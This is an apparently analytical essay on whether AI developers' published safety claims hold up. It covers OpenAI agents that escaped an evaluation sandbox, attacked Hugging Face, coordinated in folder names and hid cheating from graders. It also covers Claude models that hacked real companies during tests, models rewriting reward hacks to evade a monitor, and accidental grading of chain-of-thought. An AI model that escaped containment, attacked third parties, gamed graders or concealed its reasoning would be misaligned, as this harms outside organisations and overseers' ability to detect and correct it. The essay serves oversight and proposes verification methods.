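This affects the scores as well as the safety claims. An agent with internet access, or with notes from other agents, might find an answer without doing the work. OpenAI writes that a judge model confirmed that each successful attack used the intended flaw, but in August it reported that agents had sometimes tampered with their outputs to hide cheating from the automated graders. The card doesn't identify the runs behind its scores, so an outsider can't tell whether such tampering affected any of them. The card also lists 869 tasks in the benchmark, while the August report lists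 898. The two figures most likely come from different versions of ExploitGym, so this mismatch probably isn't a sign of a problem.

The card's most prominent cybersecurity claim is that GPT-5.6 Sol and a smaller model, Terra, "were unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets" in testing. OpenAI published this claim before the attack on Hugging Face. The takeover of the package server also did not clearly contradict the claim, because OpenAI names only the research model in its account of that takeover.

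The claim is harder to defend after 13 July. According to OpenAI, one GPT-5.6 agent ran code on a Hugging Face production server by repeating an attack that another agent had worked out, but its attempts to get much further failed. Other GPT-5.6 agents used stolen credentials from the message board. So Sol was not shown to have managed a whole attack by itself, and OpenAI can say that the claim still holds in that narrow sense. But no human was directing these agents, and OpenAI itself cites the incident in its report as proof that agents can attack "hardened production environments". A customer might well want to know that Sol can do much more in a group than it did in the tests.

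The incident also bears on OpenAI's highest risk level, Critical. A model can qualify by planning a new kind of attack on a well-defended target and carrying it out from start to finish, given only a general goal. The research model's actions look quite close to this. The system card doesn't cover that model, and OpenAI wrote in late July that it would take the matter to its safety committees after finishing its review.

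The card contained warnings about the model's behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, saw Sol attempt to cheat in 12% of samples in its cybersecurity tests, slightly less often than its predecessor. In one impossible task, the model ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert at the institute. METR found so much cheating that it did not consider its measurement of the model's abilities robust. An attentive reader could have inferred that Sol tends to leave the permitted area when it can't solve a task, but the card did not mention that agents had already been doing this inside OpenAI, with more success.

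OpenAI had not corrected the main cybersecurity claim or changed the description of ExploitGym by 25 August, five weeks after it disclosed the incident. It had made dated changes to the web version of the card by then, but on other subjects. On 3 August, for example, it added results from an automated test of how well the model resists malicious instructions.

OpenAI published a card for updated versions of the models, *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), on 6 August, the day after its staff presented the incident at the Black Hat security conference. The new card describes the models as better at finding and fixing flaws than at "reliably carrying out" autonomous attacks on hardened targets. This is softer than "unable", though a later section of the July card had also used the softer version. The new card's cybersecurity assessment relies on benchmark results and on similarity to the July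 models, and it doesn't mention Hugging Face.

Most readers of the system card won't know that a separate incident report exists. OpenAI put three dated updates at the top of its July post, and a similar note on the card, with a link to the report, would have been enough. The card could reasonably have remained a record of testing before release, with the incident itself covered in the other report.

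### OpenAI's explanations and the objections

OpenAI's main explanation is that the agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in the package server. The flaw they used in July does seem to have been unknown, but agents had already successfully attacked the same server in late May and late June. By 5 July, security staff knew that agents in these tests would attack the server and could take it over, even if they didn't know how the next attempt would work. The new flaw explains how the agents got out on 8 July better than it explains why they still had access to the server.

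The company also notes that it deliberately switched off several safeguards to measure the most the models could do. In tests after the incident, the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products made such attacks over a hundred times rarer. Testing without safeguards makes sense, since a test with them would underestimate what the model can do. But it leaves the sandbox as the main protection for everyone else, so a developer that tests this way has more reason than usual to make sure its sandbox is isolated.

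OpenAI calls the incident the result of a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. Its own figures make the combination look less surprising. The creators of ExploitGym had warned that some tasks might be impossible, and 198 have never been solved by any model at OpenAI. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had deliberately trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. A later review found that the model's attempts to probe computer systems outside its task had become more common over part of its training. OpenAI should have expected agents to look for a way out of the sandbox, even if perhaps nobody could have predicted the attack on Hugging Face in particular.

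OpenAI concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals" could have led to an earlier response. Forlini is harsher and concludes that the monitoring was inadequate. That conclusion is right for 8 to 13 July, when agents were on the internet and then inside another company's systems without OpenAI knowing. It is less fair for the earlier period, because OpenAI's tools raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July, and both times responders found out much of what had happened. In June, the decision to let the run continue did more harm than any missing alert.

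Forlini also objects that OpenAI has not published the prompt it gave the agents. The prompt would show whether the agents broke an explicit rule or never received one, which Anthropic and UK AISI both disclosed about their own incidents. The prompt does not affect whether the sandbox was secure.

OpenAI and its outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, also disagree about the agents' motive. OpenAI says the agents wanted to steal the test answers. The reviewers told Forlini that the agents could already produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI asked the reviewers to look only at 7 to 13 July. The warnings of May, 27 June and 5 July all came before that period, so the evidence on what OpenAI knew and when comes almost entirely from OpenAI. The company had little to gain by inventing dates that embarrass it, but it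 could have left out others.

### Test environments that were never offline

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records, as the software developer and blogger Willison (2026) noted. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that the review looked for signs that models could reach the internet from inside test environments. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that it had reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude models had gained access to real computer systems. It found a fourth incident in August, involving one more run.

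| Model | What happened | How the model treated the target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed | It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, and deleted records | It recognised a real company but assumed that the exercise included it |
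| An internal research model | It broke into unrelated third-party accounts | It took the internet for a replica, and stopped when it realised its mistake |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It broke into third-party systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth |

In all four cases, according to Anthropic, evaluators told the model in the prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. This failure differs from OpenAI's because there was no network control for the agents to defeat. The false statement also made the incidents harder to interpret, because a model that had been told it was in a closed simulation had a ready reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise.

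OpenAI (2026) reported a very similar case in a post on 4 August. Irregular, a security firm that tests its models, had notified it of the incident on 29 July. Irregular had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. The fictional target in one exercise happened to share its name with a real website, and a model broke into that site. OpenAI stressed that this took no sophisticated escape. Irregular paused the evaluations. It had found no effect beyond the site's own data, but its audit was still going on.

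Irregular also reported related incidents at other AI companies in the same test environment. Anthropic's summary attributes all four of its evaluations to a single unnamed outside partner, and the Opus 4.7 case also involved a fictional name that matched a real one. The partner was very probably Irregular. If so, one contractor's mistake made isolation statements false at two competing developers, and neither could have discovered it by checking its own sandboxes. The GPT-5.6 system card includes Irregular's test results for Sol, but OpenAI doesn't name the models in its Irregular case, so a reader can't tell whether those results came from the faulty environment.

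Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with its partner. In its later assessment, Anthropic calls it a misconfiguration. Both explanations may be right, but they suggest different faults. A misconfiguration is a technical mistake by whoever set up the environment, whereas a misunderstanding could mean that each company thought the other was responsible for closing the connection, or that they had never agreed it should be closed.

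Nobody noticed the incidents for months. The earliest of the first three took place in April, according to Willison, and the fourth dates from January. Each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic regularly ran these evaluations before releasing models, so it had many chances to find out that "offline" was wrong.

Anthropic's first search for such cases was incomplete, so the total of three that it announced in July was correct only for the transcripts that search had reached. To get through the transcripts quickly, Anthropic had AI agents search them, and the agents missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic came across these runs in August while collecting transcripts for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including ones from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review.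 This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

### How Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models. The company wrote that Claude had attacked real targets because it appeared to believe they were part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew much of this. It now thinks the models were too ready to treat the internet as a simulation and discounted strong signs that it was real. It also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said.

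Experiments support the new explanation. Researchers edited the evidence shown to Mythos 5 and restarted it from points in the original transcript. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model had stopped by itself in the original run, but it continued in most of the repeated runs. Opus 4.7 was much more responsive, and signs that nobody had authorised the attack made it significantly less likely to go ahead.

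The test environments are still partly to blame under the corrected explanation. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended, and that Claude should behave acceptably even when other protections fail. Both views seem right. The earlier explanation made the models look better than they were by blaming only the misconfiguration, but leaving the misconfiguration out would hide a missing control that should have been easy to find.

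Anthropic attributes its mistake in July partly to its wish to disclose the incidents quickly. OpenAI's first post, on 21 July, had a similar problem. It referred to a "pre-release model", and a week later OpenAI explained that this was a research prototype it had never planned to release. It is better for developers to publish early, but readers should give first explanations less weight than the accompanying dates and counts, and should check later for changes.

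### Tests with internet access on purpose

A model can also do harm on the internet even if every statement about isolation was true. In a cybersecurity test that started on 25 July, UK AISI gave agents live internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. Some of them acted outside the simulated networks they were supposed to attack. OpenAI reports that two of the 19 events involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved models from another company. Anthropic has confirmed that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in the test.

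UK AISI had never claimed that this test was offline, so the incident does not contradict its description of the test. The boundary consisted of instructions in the prompt, which listed the networks that agents could attack and several that they could not, but didn't explain how they were allowed to use the open internet. The institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the start, and contained the activity within about an hour. This was much faster than either company's response to its own incidents, perhaps partly because the institute knew the connection was open.

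Anthropic's September assessment does not cover the institute's test, though the company plans to study the transcripts from that test too. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks did not predict misbehaviour as severe as that in its own four incidents. Its system cards had described only milder forms. The company had never run a cybersecurity exercise that had no solution within the permitted area and mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet.

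## Statements about training: whether graders saw the model's reasoning

Anthropic and OpenAI both say that they avoid scoring a model's chain of thought in training, but both have also reported that graders saw it in some training anyway, mostly by accident. People outside the company can't detect this kind of error, though they may notice when an agent breaks out of a sandbox, as Hugging Face did in July 2026.

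### Why developers keep the reasoning away from graders

According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), reading a model's reasoning can be a far more effective way to detect misbehaviour than looking only at its actions and outputs. "Monitorability" is how well a reader can detect misbehaviour from that reasoning.

Suppose a model has to repair a program so that it passes its tests. The model can cheat by writing code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. The table shows how two graders might score three invented episodes.

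| What the model writes in its reasoning | What it does | Score if the grader sees only the code | Score if the grader also reads the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| It will look for the fault | Repairs the program | High | High |
| It will fake the answers | Fakes the answers | High | Low |
| It will look for the fault | Fakes the answers | High | High |

Showing a model's reasoning to the grader can catch cheating that the tests miss, but it can also train the model to cheat without writing about it. A model that fakes answers without saying so still scores high. If an honest fix is too hard, silent cheating is the easiest way left to get a high score, so training makes it more common. The developer may end up with about as much cheating as before and without the text that used to reveal it. A grader that sees only the code also rewards cheating, but it gives the model no reason to stop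 writing about it, so the developer can find the cheating in the transcripts and fix the tests.

To test how well a model can disguise cheating from a monitor, Anthropic took transcripts of reward hacking that its training monitor reliably caught and asked Claude Mythos Preview to rewrite them so that the monitor would be less likely to flag them. After one attempt, the monitor still caught every hack often enough to rate it a severe issue. When the model had up to ten rounds, with five versions per round, and could see the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below that threshold. Anthropic considers the multi-round test unrealistically harsh because it does not train its models against this monitor, but readers can't check that statement about training.

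### Why a breach does not show in the finished model

The reasoning of a model that never plans to cheat can look the same as that of a model that has learned to leave such plans out. Both can be calm and cooperative, and readers can't see what was omitted. Customers are even less able to tell the difference, since they may see only an automatic summary of the reasoning.

Candid reasoning doesn't prove that graders never saw it, either. A model that writes openly about cheating on a coding test may still have learned to leave out something else, or its graders may have seen too little of its reasoning to influence how it reasons.

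Published tests help somewhat. In a post for OpenAI, Korbak, Carroll and Baker studied whether models can deliberately reshape their reasoning when they know someone is monitoring it. They concluded that this ability is unlikely to be a major risk at present, but warned that a reassuring result is not enough, because direct training pressure can also damage monitorability. OpenAI has released many of its monitorability tests and added results to the system cards of earlier models, as far back as o3, though some of the tests use private or restricted data.

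Even a complete set of scores would not show how the same model would have scored if no grader had seen its reasoning, which is the most useful comparison. Only the developer can find out, by training a second copy without the error.

The direct evidence of whether graders saw the model's reasoning is the exact text each grader received in each episode, which is on the developer's servers. When staff write "we do not train on the chain of thought" in a system card, they are usually reporting a policy and their belief that a large amount of training code follows it.

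### Anthropic's statements and corrections

In less than a year, Anthropic has published at least five accounts of whether graders saw its models' reasoning during training, and the later accounts repeatedly revised the earlier ones.

| Date | Document | What Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October 2025 | Pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4 | Graders had seen Opus 4's reasoning |
| 5 December 2025 | Correction to the Opus 4.5 system card | The company had kept up its practice of not training on the reasoning |
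| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 system card | An error had exposed the reasoning in a very small number of episodes, mostly near the end of training |
| 7 April 2026 | Risk report on Mythos Preview | Another error had exposed the reasoning in about 8% of episodes, and had also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 |
| August 2026 | Risk report | There were further sources of exposure, and six models were affected |

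The AI safety organisation Redwood Research lists the Opus 4 case as the first of three incidents in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" is short for chain of thought). It attributes the exposure to unclear priorities at Anthropic about whether to avoid training against the CoT. Follow-up questions from METR helped Anthropic notice that its staff had misunderstood each other. Anthropic (2025) had set 20 August as the cutoff for its report's evidence but did not finalise the text until 26 October, after outside comments. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) followed two days later. If Anthropic had not yet settled on a rule, the exposure did not break one, but anyone who assumed there was a rule would have been wrong.

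About six weeks later, Anthropic added a paragraph to the Opus 4.5 system card. According to the change log, the company had "continued our practice of refraining from training on the model's chain of thought". The word "continued" is hard to reconcile with Opus 4. Anthropic may have started the practice after that model, or may have meant only that it never scored the reasoning on purpose. The sentence may well be true of Opus 4.5, which is not among the models that Anthropic named in April or August. But a reader in December would have taken it to describe a settled practice, which did not hold for the next model.

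That model was Opus 4.6. Anthropic corrected December's statement by disclosing the small error in the model's system card, published in February 2026. Redwood puts the affected share at under 0.01% of samples, but these could still matter because they were concentrated near the end of training, which Redwood considers particularly influential.

The February account was incomplete. On 7 April, in the risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote, "We do not train against any chains-of-thought", and then gave two exceptions. First, some training examples, based on transcripts from earlier models, had gone through filters that could read the reasoning. Second, a technical error gave the scoring code access to the reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, all of which involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, or a small set of science and engineering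 problems. This error had also affected Opus 4.6, but Anthropic had missed it in February when it disclosed a much smaller error in that model.

Anthropic's April wording was good because it put the exceptions in the same sentence as the rule, which makes the rule hard to quote without them. The company also gave a percentage and the types of task, far more detail than the December change log offered.

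The April figures did not last either. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes new estimates from the August report of the share of episodes in which the reasoning leaked and which Anthropic then trained on:

| Model | Estimated share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

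For Opus 4.6, this is at least twenty times the share affected by the error in the February card. For Mythos Preview, the estimate fell from about 8% in April to 5.1% in August, even though Anthropic had since found more sources of exposure. The two figures may not be comparable, because the August estimate covers only episodes that Anthropic trained on, while the April estimate may include some that it scored and then discarded.

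Anthropic admitted in August that it had believed almost all the sources were gone, "only to discover additional sources of CoT leakage in further analysis". Thezvi treats the new estimates as lower bounds and doubts that the problem is fully fixed. Webull, an investing platform with a news feed, reported that new controls aim to bring the share below 0.1%. This target is less comforting than "refraining", but it is a better control statement because results can show that Anthropic missed it.

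### Redwood's criticism of Anthropic

Redwood's main complaint is that Anthropic repeated the mistake. It argues that after the small error in Opus 4.6, Anthropic should have changed its development process to prevent graders from seeing the model's reasoning again. Redwood guesses, in what it calls wild speculation, that many teams were building training tasks in parallel, that any of them could make the mistake, and that nobody was responsible for checking all the tasks.

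Redwood estimates that noticing the larger error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken one person a few hours, since simple sampling and alteration tests would probably have found it. Setting up a process to catch most faulty tasks before training might have taken one person a couple of weeks. Redwood says the smaller error would have been harder to find.

The first estimate seems fair, since an error in one episode out of twelve is easy to find by checking a hundred episodes for it. The second now looks optimistic, because Anthropic knew about the problem in April, had strong reason to look hard, and still kept finding new sources. This also strengthens Redwood's broader criticism. If a company can't be confident that its training went to plan, its safety assessments are less trustworthy even when they are right. Redwood expects the problem to get worse as companies hand more development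 work to AI systems, which may overlook or cause such errors.

Redwood qualified its criticism, writing that Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on being able to monitor the chain of thought, so protecting it had not been a top priority. Redwood therefore did not take the incidents as representative of how well Anthropic generally carries out its safety work, and thought the company took more care over the central parts of its safety case.

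Anthropic's April report mostly supports this. The company wrote that it had little confidence that any leading model gives a complete and accurate picture of its reasoning, and that monitoring the reasoning is not a reliable way to detect harmful attempts in general. It relied on the weaker claim that a model is probably not doing sophisticated step-by-step thinking about a topic if its reasoning text doesn't legibly discuss it.

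Anthropic still used the weaker claim to argue that Mythos Preview would be much worse at complex tasks in secret than in the open, which is an important part of the case that staff would notice a dangerous plan. The August report also describes a monitoring system for internal use in which one monitor covers the models' extended thinking (their chain of thought). Thezvi was uneasy about how much the system depends on it.

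### OpenAI's disclosure

In the same post, Redwood cited OpenAI as the better example, applauding it for "seemingly succeeding in preventing their CoT from being optimized against". Redwood believed this because OpenAI's models seemed quite willing to write about their intention to misbehave, as o3 had done in published research, and because it had heard that people at OpenAI were putting a lot of effort into keeping the reasoning out of training.

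OpenAI made similar public statements. In the post on whether models can reshape their reasoning, Korbak and colleagues referred to OpenAI's "ongoing commitment to not applying optimization pressure directly to the CoTs" of its frontier reasoning models. They also announced that OpenAI would publish a new measurement of reasoning in its system cards, beginning with GPT-5.4 Thinking.

OpenAI later disclosed that graders had seen the chain of thought during part of the reinforcement learning for some of its recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found this by building an automatic detection system and running it over past training runs. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, which discusses OpenAI's post.

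Redwood's praise was reasonable given the available evidence, and Redwood was right to qualify it with "seemingly". It may even have been correct about o3, an older model. But Redwood's specialists in this subject had read the research and talked to people who knew the company, and they still could not tell that it had the problem they were criticising at Anthropic. An ordinary customer with only a system card could not tell either.

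A company can be sincerely committed to a rule and break it by accident, so OpenAI's statement of its commitment was not exactly false, but it was also not evidence about what happened in a particular training run. The new detection system could have confirmed or refuted a more specific claim, such as "We checked what the graders received in this model's training, and none of it included reasoning."

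### How much harm the exposure did

OpenAI investigated whether exposing its models' reasoning to graders had made that reasoning harder to monitor, and concluded that a substantial effect was unlikely. It shared an early draft with Redwood, which at first struggled to assess the main claims because the draft lacked crucial information. OpenAI then added answers to Redwood's most important questions.

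For its first argument, OpenAI compared the verdicts of graders that saw the reasoning with those of graders that didn't. The two groups agreed about as often as two groups that both lacked the reasoning but had slightly different instructions. OpenAI also found that its monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. It repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

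Redwood considers this moderately strong evidence because it rules out a large effect, though there could still be a small one. For example, if different instructions alone make graders disagree 3% of the time, the comparison could miss a 1% change caused by the reasoning.

Whether 1% matters depends on how much training there was. Redwood guesses at ten trillion tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write:

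1% × 1.5% × 10 trillion = 1.5 billion tokens

Redwood thinks it plausible that even this small amount is more reinforcement learning than almost any study of how quickly such training damages monitorability has used. OpenAI knows the actual amount but treats it as commercially sensitive.

Redwood also describes one way the reasoning could have got worse without anyone noticing. Suppose the model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader marked it down only in those. That would be 0.1% of 1.5%, or 15 in every million episodes (Redwood's text gives ten times as many, apparently by mistake). Over a long training run, the model might learn to stop mentioning the desire while its reasoning stayed otherwise the same, so the monitorability score would not change. OpenAI staff told Redwood that they thought this unlikely but could not share their reasons.

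OpenAI addressed the question of scale with experiments that deliberately put pressure on models' reasoning. All but one used more affected samples than any released model had, and the pressure was not enough to change the properties OpenAI was testing, which included how confident the reasoning sounded. Redwood finds this compelling for those properties. But training may change some habits much faster than others, and Redwood would like to see similar experiments on whether a model occasionally mentions bad intentions.

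Redwood wrote that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about releasing the affected models. It put the chance that the exposure had taught them to suppress mentions of power-seeking goals, or of something similarly worrying, at perhaps 3%. Even if it had, Redwood expected that a model's reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do damage. But the reasoning would no longer provide earlier evidence that the model had bad goals, and models trained partly on its output might inherit the problem.

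These judgements depend on how much a reader trusts OpenAI. Redwood says the post looks very reasonable if the gaps in it have favourable explanations, but is "absolutely not convincing" to someone who assumes that OpenAI picked its evidence to reassure people. That assumption seems too harsh, because OpenAI volunteered the problem and revised its post in response to criticism. But OpenAI could still have underestimated the consequences of its error, and only OpenAI can see most of the evidence.

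Anthropic was less reassuring about its own case, writing in April that it did not know whether the error had significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, though some effect was plausible. It also disclosed that in some cases the reasoning reached preference models, which are trained to judge which responses people would prefer and could easily mark down an openly stated plan to cheat. There is a decent argument for little or no effect where the grader was a simple program, such as one that inspects a finished spreadsheet. In office work or computer use, a grader mainly needs to check whether the model completed the task, and if the scoring code ignored the reasoning, training put no pressure on it.

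The results from SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model has to carry out a secret side task without getting caught, were also a warning sign. Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of attempts with long chains of thought, compared with roughly 0% for earlier models. Anthropic called this a modest but notable change in the model's ability to control what its reasoning contains.

By August, according to thezvi's summary, Anthropic believed that the exposure had substantially damaged the monitorability of Mythos Preview, and that the SHADE-Arena results reflected this damage. It had not found that the reasoning was less faithful to the model's actual thinking. The August conclusion about monitorability is much worse than April's "uncertain", and worse than anything OpenAI reported about its own models. Part of the change in the test results could still be due to Mythos Preview being more capable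 in general, and separating the two causes would require a copy of the model trained without the error.

Redwood suspects that the accidents matter less than other parts of training. In the post on Anthropic, Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed that the company's models write down significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, mainly because they don't distinguish strongly between the space for thinking and the space for answers. Graders have to score the answers, so a model that learns to make its answers look good may make its reasoning look good as well. This could happen even if the developer hid every chain of thought from every grader.

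People's decisions about training can also put pressure on a model to hide things. Anthropic does not train directly against its monitors, but its staff sometimes change the training because of what the monitors find. The company tries to limit the risk by looking for the root cause of a problem and by developing fixes without repeatedly testing them against the same monitors. Thezvi argues that any use of monitoring results beyond an emergency alarm will push models towards hiding things. That may be too strict, since a developer that finds serious misbehaviour can hardly ignore it, but the pressure exists even when graders do not see the model's reasoning.

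Models can also inherit the problem from earlier models. Early in the training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic used transcripts from earlier models, which had themselves learned from still earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Redwood thinks that routes like this could easily matter more than the tiny share of training that OpenAI disclosed, and that activists or company staff would be wrong to focus too much on keeping graders away from the reasoning.

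## How a developer can test its statements before publishing them

Anthropic and OpenAI both told the public that they kept graders from seeing their models' reasoning, then discovered that some graders had seen it. A developer can catch such an error much more easily than any reader, because it has the training records, network settings and alert history and can run experiments on its own systems. Most of the checks cost little compared with training a model. Making sure that someone does them and that the results reach whoever is writing the statement is harder.

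### Five steps before publication

Suppose a draft system card contains the sentence "Our cybersecurity evaluations run without internet access." The developer could take it through five steps.

1. Name one person as the owner of the sentence. The owner decides which models, machines and dates it covers, and answers for it if it turns out to be wrong.
2. Attach the configuration that was in force on those dates, exported from the machines that ran the evaluations. A template shows only what somebody intended.
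3. Test the control, and record the date, the method and the number of attempts.
4. Search incident and alert records for anything that contradicts the sentence.
5. Have someone outside the model team approve the wording, with the power to narrow it or take it out.

The approver should come from outside the team that built the model, because team members know what the sentence was supposed to mean and tend to read it that way, and they usually want to release on time. Approval should come after the last edit, since an editor can easily strengthen a claim by changing "restricted" to "isolated".

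A sentence that fails one of these steps can often be narrowed until it passes. The example might become "From 7 July, our evaluation sandboxes had no direct internet connection but could reach one package server." METR (2026) similarly limited a statement about its own evaluations, writing that it had done an "initial scan" and "currently" had no evidence of agents hacking third parties. Readers can tell what the statement is based on and that it may change. Including the number of transcripts scanned would have made it more informative.

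### How many episodes to check

A developer can test a statement that graders did not see the reasoning by drawing training episodes at random and reading exactly what the grader received. If a share *p* of episodes showed the grader the reasoning, *n* random samples would miss all of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At the 8% that Anthropic reported in April, 100 samples would miss every such episode with probability 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%, but a sample of that size would be much more likely to miss a rarer fault.

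| Share of episodes that are faulty | Chance that 100 samples find at least one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 1% | About 30,000 |

Redwood Research suggested checking 100 samples for Anthropic's larger error, and added that whoever reads them has to know that the reasoning isn't supposed to be there. The developer needs more samples if readers miss some faults. If a reader misses one faulty sample in three, it takes about 45,000 samples to have a 95% chance of catching a fault that affects 0.01% of them.

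The table assumes that each sample is an independent draw from all the episodes. But training faults tend to cluster, because the same code usually produces every episode in a training environment (a set of tasks with its own tools and scoring). Anthropic's 8% error affected only three kinds of task. If a reviewer reads 20 episodes from each of five environments, and a fault affects either every episode in an environment or none, the 100 episodes amount to only five independent checks. With 8% of environments faulty, the reviewer would miss the problem about two times in three.

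Sampling episodes from each environment can find a fault confined to one small environment with far fewer checks than sampling at random from all episodes. Suppose a developer has 2,000 environments, and every episode in one small environment is faulty. If that environment supplies 0.01% of all episodes, random sampling needs 30,000 checks for a 95% chance of finding a faulty episode. Checking one episode from each environment takes 2,000 checks and is certain to find one. If only half the episodes in that environment are faulty, checking five from each environment takes 10,000 checks and has a 97% chance of finding at least one.

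The sample should also cover every stage of training, with extra episodes from the end, where faults may matter most. The owner has to repeat the check whenever someone adds or edits an environment. Redwood points out that before training starts, a developer may not have a representative set of environments to sample from.

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic reviewed its training environments one by one. It froze changes to them for about a month, flagged more than 10% of those in its production mix for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks, and reinstated each one only after fixing it. But human reviewers wrongly dismissed some automatic flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training longer. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. A developer could also have a second person recheck a random sample of the dismissals.

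### What a series of clean tests can support

When *n* random tests find no failures, the true failure rate is probably below about 3/*n*. If the failure rate is *p*, the chance that all *n* tests pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls as *p* rises, and it reaches 5% when *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

A developer that finds no leaked reasoning in 3,000 random episodes can say, with 95% confidence, that reasoning leaks in fewer than 0.1% of episodes, the target Anthropic set in August. It can't say that reasoning never leaks, however many episodes it samples. A rate of 0.1% may be too high for some controls, since it would mean 50 failures in 50,000 evaluation runs.

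The 3/*n* bound works for accidents, where future runs resemble the tests, but not against an agent that searches for weaknesses. A sandbox with one obscure flaw might pass 3,000 ordinary tests because none of them triggered it, then fail as soon as an agent searched for weaknesses. If that agent tells others about the flaw, as OpenAI's agents did, the failure rate can rise from almost 0% to almost 100% in an afternoon.

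Retesting known weak points can miss new ones, as OpenAI's experience in July shows. After the package server went down, OpenAI blocked the known weak points and restricted the kinds of request that agents could send. By 8 July, agents were writing their notes to each other in folder names instead of in files. A test of the old weak points could have passed on 7 July without detecting the method agents were using the next day.

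Before a developer claims that a sandbox can hold a capable agent, someone should try to escape from it. Anthropic now asks its outside testing partners to give this job to the model they are about to evaluate. The model first studies the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then tries to escape, under close human supervision and with no internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. It is instructed to stop and report if it succeeds. Partners should also confirm that each task has a solution, because agents facing an impossible task often look for a way around it.

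If the model fails to escape, the developer can truthfully write that this model did not escape in the time it had. That is much stronger evidence than 3,000 ordinary runs, but it goes out of date when a stronger model arrives. The result also depends on the model trying hard and reporting honestly, so testers should compare its report with the network logs.

### Changing only the reasoning

Redwood describes an alteration test that can show, across many episodes, whether a grader responds to a model's reasoning. The developer replaces the reasoning in a finished episode, leaves the commands, code and final answer unchanged, and scores the episode again. If the grader is a fixed program, any change in the score proves that the reasoning affected it. If the grader is a model, it may give the same work a 7 one time and an 8 the next, so the developer must first score unaltered episodes repeatedly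 to measure that variation. Detecting a shift half as large takes about four times as many episodes.

Replacing one bland paragraph with another may not change the score even if the grader reads every word, so the replacement text should include something the grader would probably penalize, such as an open plan to fake the results. It should also include whatever the developer most wants a model to be candid about, such as a desire for power, even if models rarely mention it.

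An unchanged score supports the statement "the reasoning did not affect scores in this test", but not the stronger statement "graders did not see the reasoning", because a grader can receive text and ignore it. To test the stronger statement, the developer could put a random string of characters in the reasoning and search for it in everything the grader receives. This could still miss a leak if another program summarises the reasoning first and drops the string, so somebody also needs to read a sample of the grader's inputs.

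If graders have already been shown the reasoning, the developer needs to know how much it affected their scores. Redwood Research proposes comparing the scores of graders that are shown the reasoning with those of graders that aren't, then dividing the average difference by the normal spread of scores in training. Redwood assumes that the pressure on the reasoning grows in proportion to this ratio. If so, an average difference of one ten-thousandth of the normal spread, over a million episodes, would change the reasoning about as much as 100 episodes in which the reasoning alone decided the score. Redwood knows of no strong evidence against this assumption but hasn't been able to confirm it, and thinks the companies' own training teams probably know much more.

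### Testing the network block

A network restriction is easiest to test when the policy is specific. *Sandbox Network Isolation*, part of the documentation for METR's evaluation software Hawk, describes such a policy. By default, a Hawk sandbox can reach only the other parts of its own task and a service that looks up names. In strict mode, evaluators list by exact name any outside host that the sandbox may contact, and the software overrides a task configured for more access. A developer could test each of these rules from inside the sandbox.

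| Rule in METR's documentation | Test | Result that supports the rule |
|---|---|---|
| No internet access by default | Contact a server that the tester controls, by name and by numerical address | Both attempts fail, and the server's own log shows no visit |
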